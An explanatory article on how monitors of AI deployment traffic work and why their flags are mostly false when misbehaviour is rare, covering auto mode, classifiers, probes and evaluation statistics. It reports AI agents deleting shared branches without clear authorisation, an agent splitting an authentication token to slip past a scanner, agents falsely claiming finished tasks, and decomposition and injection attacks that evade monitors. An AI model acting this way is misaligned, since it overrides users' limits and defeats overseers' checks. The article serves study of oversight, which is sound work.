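# Why Monitors of AI Deployment Traffic Produce Mostly False Alarms, and What They Miss

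## What does a monitor on deployment traffic do?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests and stay within their instructions, but this training is not fully reliable. People find wordings that get around it (jailbreaks), and a model that works on its own for hours can overstep its instructions without being asked to. Developers therefore add a monitor, a program that reads the prompts sent to the deployed model and the replies and commands it produces, and scores them for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour here means whatever the developer wants the monitor to find.

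Monitors on deployment traffic look for two kinds of harm. In misuse, the harm starts with the user, who wants help with something like making a chemical weapon or breaking into a network. In the other kind, the user wants something ordinary, and the model takes an action that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do this. The agent may be overeager and exceed its permission in order to finish the job. It may misjudge how far the effects of a command reach. Text planted in a file or web page may hijack it (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its monitor to overeagerness and misjudgement, because it had examples of them from internal testing, and wrote that it did not currently see misalignment of this kind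 in practice.

Most public statistics on monitors cover either misuse or coding agents that overreach. Statistics on models that deliberately work against their users or developers are scarce, and a monitor's success at stopping careless deletions is weak evidence of how well it would detect such models.

### One session, from command to flag

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a shell command. The tool's output is then added to the conversation. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

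In auto mode, a monitor handles the approvals that a user would otherwise click through. File reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked because they either change nothing or make changes that the user can review and reverse. Most shell commands (including the delete command), web requests and operations outside the project go to the monitor. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' output. Anthropic left out the prose so that the agent could not argue the monitor into a bad decision, and the tool output because hostile instructions enter through it. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

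The monitor's prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and directions for deciding what the user has authorised. On the first pass, the monitor answers yes or no in a single token on whether to block the action. If the answer is yes, it reasons about the same material on a second pass before deciding. Here the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so the monitor blocks the command. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it instead of the tool's output, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person has to step in.

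Most monitors produce a score and flag when it exceeds a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several samples from the monitor. In its set-up, the first message whose score reaches the threshold is the first flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also stops more innocent work. Auto mode has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. Its first pass is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions while missing 6.6% of a set of 52 real overeager ones. Adding a more careful second pass reduces false flags to 0.4% of harmless actions but raises misses to 17%.

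### Three kinds of monitor

Auto mode's monitor is a prompted language model, which means a general-purpose model that receives written instructions along with the traffic. The model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its operator can change the policy by editing the instructions.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that a developer has trained further on labelled examples, only to tell harmful traffic from harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that monitors for misuse. It is a small Claude model trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of what is and is not acceptable on the subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

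A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyber-attack requests, and this work informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini models. Probes need very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. This saving comes with some loss of accuracy. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compared the three kinds of monitor on requests about biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a fine-tuned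 classifier one-fiftieth the size of the guarded model, though the study didn't test attacks aimed directly at the probes. Developers often combine kinds of monitor in a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs little computation passes suspicious traffic to a more accurate one that needs more.

Every kind of monitor depends on someone's description of what to look for. A known category is a kind of misbehaviour covered by the monitor's rules or training examples, and misbehaviour outside these categories is novel. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, so the description is always incomplete.

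### What happens to a flag

The most direct use of a flag is to block an action immediately, as with the delete command. Blocking only works if the flag comes in time. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only when its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the tool call that completes the harm. In their prompt-injection sessions, the median length of that window is two messages. That leaves no time for a person to review the flag, so a false alarm immediately blocks innocent work. The effect on the user varies widely. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another route, and Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. But a toxicology student whose legitimate question is refused may go without the answer.

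A flag can also send the case to a person, either the user or a reviewer with a queue of cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal agent that works for very long stretches. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who checks what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a freely downloadable classifier, suggests automatically blocking a high-confidence case of cyber abuse and sending a less certain case of another type to a stronger classifier or to human review. The review budget is the number of flags that people can examine in a given time, so each false alarm takes up attention that a real case might have needed.

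The remaining use is counting: a developer wants to know how often something happens, or whether it happens less after a change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an exercise of this sort. The company took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and used a model to grade each again for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. (These are shares of flagged sessions, and they do not give the frequency of such harm in all sessions.)

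When a monitor is used only to count conversations, its false alarms interrupt nobody, but they inflate the count. Suppose 5 conversations in 10,000 really are of the kind being counted, and the monitor finds them all but wrongly flags another 5. The reported figure is then double the true one. The same problem arises when counting cases of distress rather than misbehaviour. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

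### Right and wrong flags

Every item a monitor checks is either misbehaviour or innocent, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below cover 1,000 actions by a coding agent.

| | Misbehaviour | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that really is misbehaviour: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate, also known as the false-negative rate, is the rest, 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent traffic that the monitor flags: 32 out of 990, or about 3.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are real misbehaviour, 8 out of 40, or 20%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or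 wrongly, which comes to 40 in 1,000, or 4%. It follows from the others:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent actions that are flagged. People easily confuse it with the share of flags that are false. In the table the first is 3.2% and the second is 80%. The second is much higher because there are far fewer flags than innocent actions. For the same reason, precision depends on how much misbehaviour the traffic contains. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, notes that precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare.

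Published accounts also do not always distinguish flag rate from false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested their finished system on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for general readers, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. The flag rate alone does not show how many of the flags were correct. If hardly any were, the two rates would be almost equal, and if half were, the false-positive rate would be about 0.025%.

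### Per what?

A monitor may score an exchange (a prompt with its reply), an action (one tool call by an agent) or a session (a whole conversation or agent run), and a false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% is per action. If a session contains 25 checked actions and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 10%, so the same monitor on the same work could have a rate of 0.4% per action and 10% per session. With 100 checked actions, the chance is about 33%. At Gusto, a payroll-software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, according to Anthropic. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, and Anthropic gives no session lengths, so the match with the 10% calculated for 25 actions may be a coincidence.

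Base rates also depend on the unit being counted. Cyber Daily quotes OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two definitions differ slightly, but even if they were identical, the percentages of users and messages might not match.

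The choice of unit also affects what a monitor can find. OpenAI describes a case in which its long-running agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable on its own, and it built its new monitor to read the whole run.

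Scores and labels can apply to different units. Pramod and colleagues score each message but label whole sessions, so a single high score flags the session, and a longer innocent session is more likely to set off a false alarm. Developers also choose what counts as one action. Anthropic treats a chain of shell commands joined on one line as one action, where another developer might count each command separately.

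## Why are most flags false when misbehaviour is rare?

In the table of coding-agent actions above, one action in a hundred was misbehaviour, and four out of five flags were false. Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer in deployment traffic, and the rarer it is, the larger the share of flags that are false. This happens even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake on any single item, because there are so many innocent items it could wrongly flag.

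Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them involve misbehaviour, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The monitor scores each session once, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Every day it flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 1% of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, or about 100,000. A reviewer who opens a flagged session at random has a 0.09% chance of finding misbehaviour.

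### The formula for precision

The same calculation works for any traffic. Write π for the base rate, r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and N for the number of items. Then πN items are misbehaviour, and the monitor flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N items are innocent, and the monitor flags (1 − π)fN of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N and gives the precision:

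precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. In the example, πr is 0.000009 and (1 − π)f is about 0.01, so false flags outnumber true ones by more than 1,100 to 1.

If the developer improves the monitor until f is 0.05%, which equals the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported on live traffic, false flags fall to about 5,000 a day and precision rises to 1.8%. The monitor now raises a twentieth as many false flags as before, but they still make up more than 98% of all its flags. For half the flags to be true, the monitor could raise only 90 false flags a day, the same as the number of true ones, among almost 10 million innocent sessions. That requires an f of about 9 in a million.

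In general, half the flags are true when the false-positive rate f equals πr/(1 − π), which is almost exactly πr when misbehaviour is rare. A flag therefore becomes more likely to be right than wrong only once f falls a little below the base rate π. For nine flags in ten to be true, f has to be one-ninth of the value at which half are true, or about 1 in a million in this example.

### How much a flag changes the odds

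Dividing the true flags by the false flags, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is true:

odds after a flag = odds before × r/f

Before a flag, the odds that a session is bad are π/(1 − π). A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, r/f, which measures how much more often the monitor flags a bad session than an innocent one. For the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, this ratio is 90, so a flag raises the odds from 1:99,999 to 1:1,111. The chance that the session is bad rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

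So even this poor monitor is informative. In 100 days, a team that reads 1,000 sessions a day would find about one bad session by picking at random from all sessions, and about 90 by picking at random from the flagged ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for systems that look for hackers among a company's users. Acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Whether a 1-in-1,100 chance justifies a review depends on what the review costs and how bad the misbehaviour is.

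The absence of a flag also multiplies the odds that a session is bad by (1 − r)/(1 − f), which is about 0.1 here. An unflagged session therefore has roughly a 1 in a million chance of being bad. This means that about 99.9999% of the sessions the monitor passes are innocent, but 99.999% of all sessions were innocent before monitoring, and 10 bad sessions a day still get through.

### Why precision depends mostly on false positives

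In the odds form, doubling recall (r) improves the odds that a flag is correct as much as halving the false-positive rate (f) does. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so a monitor that already finds 90% of misbehaviour can improve those odds by only a ninth by raising recall. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. The false-positive rate has far more room to fall, and cutting it to a hundredth of its current value would make the odds a hundred times better.

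Low recall is equally hard to notice from the flags. If the monitor found only 45 of the 100 bad sessions each day, precision would fall from 0.09% to 0.045%, and a reviewer working through the queue would hardly see the difference, even though 55 bad sessions a day would go unflagged instead of 10.

### Why test results look so much better

If the developer tests the same monitor on 1,000 bad sessions and 1,000 innocent ones, it flags 900 of the bad sessions and, with a false-positive rate of 1%, 10 of the innocent ones. Its precision is then 98.9%. On the service's real traffic its precision was only 0.09%, because bad sessions were a much smaller share of the total.

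Tests of this kind are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous agents. Where a test set contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then ran their own detectors on synthetic agent sessions, some of them hijacked by planted instructions, and calculated what share of flags would be true if hijackings were rarer. One detector was a simple statistical classifier that uses which tools the agent called and features such as the length of the run. Given one hijacked session and one that was not, it scores the hijacked one higher about 88% of the time. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of the others.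 If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its flags would be true, or about twelve false flags for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% of its flags would be true.

The formula treats f as a fixed property of the monitor, but f also depends on the traffic. In the same experiment, the classifier flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions and 39% of a set of deliberately difficult ones. With 2% of sessions hijacked, precision would be 11.7% if all the innocent traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it were difficult. A developer whose customers work in security research or medicine may have a much higher proportion of difficult sessions in its traffic than in its test set.

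In an earlier case from computer security, precision also dropped in use. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, built a classifier for malicious commands that use programs already present on a computer. Its precision averaged 99.8% in testing, but it produced far more false positives than expected on a live stream of commands from many client machines. Stamp attributed the excess to the base rate but does not report how many false positives there were. The base rate may not be the whole explanation, because the live commands may also have differed from the test commands in ways that raised f.

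Even on test data, a large share of the alarms from current agent monitors can be false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were on safe runs in four combinations of monitor and dataset. If unsafe runs are rarer in deployment than in those datasets, a larger share of alarms would be false there, other things being equal.

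### How false alarms build up over a session

The monitor in the example scores each session once. When a monitor scores every action, as auto mode's does, each action is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate per action is f, the share of innocent sessions with at least one false alarm in n checked actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which gave 33% for auto mode over 100 actions. If every session on the invented service had 100 actions, and the developer sent each session with a block to a reviewer, about 3.3 million innocent sessions a day would join the queue. Precision would be about 0.003% even if the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions. To keep the false-alarm rate per session at 1%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.01%.

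Auto mode creates no such queue, but Anthropic acknowledges that even 0.4% would be a serious usability problem for long tasks if every false positive ended the session. Session length varies widely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one engineer at Gusto who works in bursts of about twenty minutes and another, at the self-driving company Nuro, who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The overnight session has far more opportunities for a false alarm, so a single per-session false-positive rate, averaged over all users, would describe neither engineer well.

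False alarms within a session are probably not independent. A session spent clearing out old backups contains many innocent deletions, and a monitor that wrongly flags the first is likely to flag the next. The average stays at 0.4 false alarms per session of 100 actions, but they fall on fewer sessions. If they always came in groups of four within a session, only 10% of sessions would have any. If the monitor flagged every action in some sessions and none in the rest, the share would be 0.4%. The share can't exceed 40%, which would require every false alarm to fall in a different session, so the 33% calculated by assuming independence is close to the maximum.

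Clustering is much worse for the few users it affects, particularly under a rule that stops the agent after three blocks in a row. If false blocks occurred independently at an average rate of 0.4% of actions, about 6 in every million sessions of 100 actions would contain three in a row. If each false block instead had an even chance of being followed by another, perhaps because the agent retries with a similar command, the same average rate would wrongly stop about 5% of sessions.

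Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that flags a session if it flags any step. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions, the monitor flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of those not hijacked when it used an open Llama model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% and 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision (the share of flagged sessions that were hijacked) would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On the synthetic sessions, however, the stronger model raised more false alarms, with Claude flagging 31% of sessions that were not hijacked and Llama 22%.

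### The same problem in intrusion detection

Long before anyone monitored language models, computer-security researchers applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs or traffic for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limited such systems. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is.

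Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 1 in 50,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

With perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make 66% of the alarms true. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are true at best. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 means only about 100 false alarms daily. One person might be able to check them all, but Axelsson thought that nobody would still care after so many false alarms. He thought operators would lose trust even in a system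 that was wrong half the time. He relied on studies of power stations and factories for this, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

He then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so he estimated that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true. A few came close to what he required, but he left open whether they would do as well outside the test. He acknowledged that his assumed probabilities were subjective and that using ten records as the unit partly avoided a real difficulty. He thought that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

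Two decades after Axelsson's paper, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found little improvement. Most machine-learning detectors had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, and the best reached about 1 in 1,000. Rates had fallen tenfold at most, while traffic volume had grown by considerably more.

Erbacher used a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, which is about 120 million packets (the small units in which a network carries data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can examine 12 alarms an hour, the site needs about 37,000 analysts on each shift, or 148,000 for four shifts.

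This calculation is better read as an illustration than as a staffing estimate, because it treats every packet as a separate case. One harmless download contains many packets, and an analyst who recognised it could dismiss them together. Erbacher says that counting by session is less problematic. A common reply is that analysts can skip most false alarms at a glance, but he objects that nobody has validated this. He also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Companies evidently run tools that raise far fewer alarms than the research detectors in his calculation would.

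Erbacher also wants researchers to stop reporting accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, because correctly ignored innocent items make up nearly all of the total. In the 10-million-session example, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

### How far the comparison with AI traffic goes

The same formula applies to a language model's traffic, and there are again too few people to read the flags. But some of the formula's inputs are more favourable.

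The base rate depends partly on the size of the unit being monitored. A session contains far more than a log record or a packet, so counting by session leaves fewer innocent items for each real case. If every session on the invented service contained 100 actions, and every bad session contained one bad action, the base rate would be 1 in 100,000 per session but 1 in 10 million per action. A monitor that reads whole sessions therefore works with a base rate a hundred times higher, though it has more material to judge at once.

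A prompt also gives a monitor more information than a packet does, since it usually states in ordinary language what somebody wants. This may help explain why Cunningham and colleagues could reach a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. If nearly all those flags were false, that is still 50 times the false-positive rate Axelsson asked for, although the units differ. AI developers can also often act on a flag without involving a person, as auto mode does. Axelsson's argument depends on an officer who reads every alarm and gradually stops believing them, so it has less force where a false alarm leads only to a retry.

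Other differences make monitoring AI traffic harder. Axelsson's officer was responsible for a couple of dozen users, whereas a large AI developer's reviewers divide an entire service's traffic among themselves. At his required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the invented service would still produce 100 false flags a day. The base rate may also be less stable. Axelsson could assume one or two intrusions a day, but when a single model serves all users, a fault introduced in an update might appear in thousands of sessions at once. Precision would then jump without any change to the monitor, so precision measured before the update would not predict precision after it.

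### If misbehaviour is more common than feared

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and the real one may be higher. Developers can only estimate it, and a monitor's precision depends heavily on it. The table gives the precision of a monitor with 90% recall at three base rates.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 sessions bad | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
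| 0.05% | 64% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 9 in a million | 99% | 50% | 9% |

The reply is partly right. If the rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 1,000, about two in three flags from the monitor with a 0.05% false-positive rate are true, and reviewers could reasonably treat them as probable cases. With a 1% false-positive rate, more than nine flags in ten are still false. But the rate of misbehaviour could also be lower. At 1 in a million, even the monitor with a false-positive rate of 9 in a million produces ten false flags for every true one.

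*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict harmful behaviour by other models, assumes a higher base rate of 8%. At that rate, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 89%. The 8% is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only the closest available proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. That rate may be reasonable for some forms of misuse, but it would be surprising for deliberate sabotage by a model.

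Some agent failures are common, and a fairly crude detector can do well at finding them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have completed a task when they have not. When its detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs on one benchmark, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim and that the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. This false-positive rate is five times that of the poor monitor in the example, whose precision was 0.09%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector's precision would fall from 50% to about 0.01%.

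A higher base rate improves precision only because there is more misbehaviour to find. At 1 in 1,000, the invented service would have 10,000 bad sessions a day, and a monitor with 90% recall would miss 1,000 of them. Axelsson made the same point about computer networks. If intrusions were common enough to give acceptable precision, at 30% of activity or more, the site would already have a serious problem.

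## How can a monitor's errors be measured when true cases are rare?

Precision depends on a monitor's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate of misbehaviour. A developer can estimate the first two on test cases before deployment, but can measure the base rate only on live traffic. Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a very large number of innocent cases, and real misbehaviour is so rare that an estimate of recall may rest on a few dozen examples.

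### Good scores for an unusable monitor

The monitor in the earlier example has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On the test set of 1,000 bad and 1,000 innocent sessions, it would classify 1,890 correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. On the live traffic, its accuracy would be about 99%, but a program that never flags anything would be more accurate.

Researchers often report F1 instead, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean). In counts:

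F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false flags + misses)

On the test set, the monitor has 900 true flags, 10 false flags and 100 misses, so its F1 is 0.94. On a day of live traffic, it has 90 true flags, about 100,000 false flags and 10 misses, so its F1 is 0.002. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark for this reason. People who build a benchmark choose its base rate, which is usually far higher than in any deployment, so F1 on a benchmark poorly predicts how a monitor will perform in use.

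F1 can also rank two monitors in the wrong order. Suppose a second monitor finds only 80% of bad sessions but wrongly flags just 1 innocent session in 10,000. Its F1 on the balanced test set is 0.89, lower than the first monitor's. On live traffic it finds 80 bad sessions a day instead of 90 but raises about 1,000 false flags instead of 100,000, so most developers would choose it.

Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not depend on the base rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the area covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a large service can use only the lowest rates. Those below 1 in 1,000 make up a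 thousandth of the curve's width, so a monitor's performance there barely affects its AUC.

Two monitors with an AUC of 0.99 can find very different shares of bad sessions at the low false-positive rates that matter. Suppose the first monitor's scores for bad and innocent sessions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. It finds 83% of bad sessions at a false-positive rate of 1%, 58% at 0.1%, and 16% at 1 in 100,000. The second monitor scores 98% of bad sessions above every innocent one and cannot distinguish the other 2% from innocent traffic. It finds about 98% at all three rates.

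Pramod and colleagues report smaller differences of this kind. One of their tests uses decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless one at a time. Two of the monitors had almost the same AUC, 0.904 and 0.911. With each limited to flagging at most 10% of innocent sessions, the first found 78% of the attacks and the second 94%, so the first missed more than three times as many.

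Recall at a stated, very low false-positive rate is more informative, because it gives the share of misbehaviour found for a known number of false flags. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive limit of 10%, which would mean a million false flags a day on the invented service. Even the 2% limit they cite from earlier research on supervising untrusted models would mean 200,000. They could not have tested a much stricter limit, because their data has only 583 innocent sessions for decomposition attacks and 947 for prompt injection. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a monitor would be expected to raise less than one false alarm on either set.

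A monitor can also look better than it is if researchers pick the threshold that works best on the same cases they report, because some of its success is then luck. Pramod and colleagues measured this effect on decomposition attacks, using the share of attacks in which a monitor's first flag came at the right time. When they instead fixed the threshold beforehand on separate innocent sessions, that share fell by about 12 percentage points on average for monitors based on one model. Even the best of those monitors had reached only 50% before the drop.

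### Ties at the top of the scale

Some monitors cannot meet the false-positive limit at any threshold. A prompted language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 may give many innocent sessions a 10. The strictest threshold still flags every session that scores 10, so the false-positive rate cannot fall below the share of innocent sessions with that score.

In the prompt-injection test, Pramod and colleagues found that one monitor's false-positive rate could not be brought below 63%, and another's could not be brought below 86%. The innocent sessions in this test also contained planted instructions, but the agent had refused to follow them. Both monitors judged the conversation's content rather than the agent's actions, which probably explains why they gave top scores to so many innocent sessions. When the researchers asked the first monitor to rate the agent's current action instead, it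 found 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit on false positives.

The usual measure, AUC, would also have revealed the problem with those two monitors, because both had values close to 0.5. But a monitor can have a high AUC and still have no threshold within the 10% limit. If it gave the top score to every bad session and to 11% of innocent ones, for example, its AUC would be about 0.945. On a large service, far fewer ties would cause a problem. If 0.1% of innocent sessions received the top score, the invented service would have 10,000 false flags a day at the strictest setting.

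A finer scale may separate the tied sessions, but only if the monitor has some basis for ranking them. Pramod and colleagues already average five ratings for most of their monitors, but a session rated ten all five times still averages ten. In another of their designs, one prompted model read the untrusted text and a second gave the verdict. This monitor gave the maximum score to about a quarter of innocent sessions in the decomposition test. The researchers attributed most of this to the first model's summary influencing the second model's verdict, which is a fault in the monitor's design.

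### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on n innocent cases. Its actual false-positive rate f may still be above zero, since the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−fn) when f is small. That chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3. A developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that f is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. A single false alarm raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in 100,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million cases.

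Public benchmarks are much smaller. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 question-answering, coding and reasoning cases, half of which involve misbehaviour. It reports the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, so the artificial 50% base rate does not distort its results as it would precision or F1. But even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,505 innocent cases, the result would show only that its false-positive rate was below 0.2%. That could still mean up to 20,000 false flags a day on the invented service.

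Anthropic reports that auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from a larger test, on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. That is about 40 false alarms, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the interval assumes that the calls are independent. If many of them came from the same sessions, and false alarms cluster within a session, the true uncertainty is larger. The rule of three also assumes independence, so a developer who generates 300,000 innocent prompts by rewording a few hundred originals has much less evidence than the count suggests.

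Recall is harder to measure because real cases are so few. Auto mode missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions (17%), which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for its miss rate. Narrowing that interval to three percentage points either side would take about 600 cases. Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

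The interval also doesn't account for a likely bias. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If the monitor also tends to miss the actions that people miss, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

Developers can generate synthetic misbehaviour in any quantity, but recall on synthetic cases may not match recall on real ones. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses. Real cases might be easier to catch than these attacks, or harder in ways the testers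 did not think of.

### When the labels are in dispute

These calculations assume that every case is labelled correctly. When misbehaviour is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can ruin a measurement. Suppose people label all 10 million sessions on the invented service and wrongly mark 0.1% of the innocent ones as misbehaviour. The labels would then include about 10,000 false cases and the 100 real ones. A perfect monitor that flagged only the 100 real cases would seem to have a recall of about 1%.

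Mislabeling bad sessions as innocent can also make a monitor's false-positive rate look too high. A developer might test that rate on 300,000 live sessions, assuming that all are innocent. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, about three would be bad. A perfect monitor would flag those three, and the developer would count them as false alarms and fail to show that the false-positive rate was below 1 in 100,000. The developer can correct this by reading every flagged session in the sample, which is practical when there are only a few.

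Reading a transcript does not always settle whether it shows misbehaviour, because people can disagree about what counts. An OpenAI system card (a report on testing and safeguards published with a model) describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3 and had the monitor classify each ten times. The monitor rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On another 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline severity 3, the figure was 69%. Counting all 84 as severity 3 would lower recall to about 76%.

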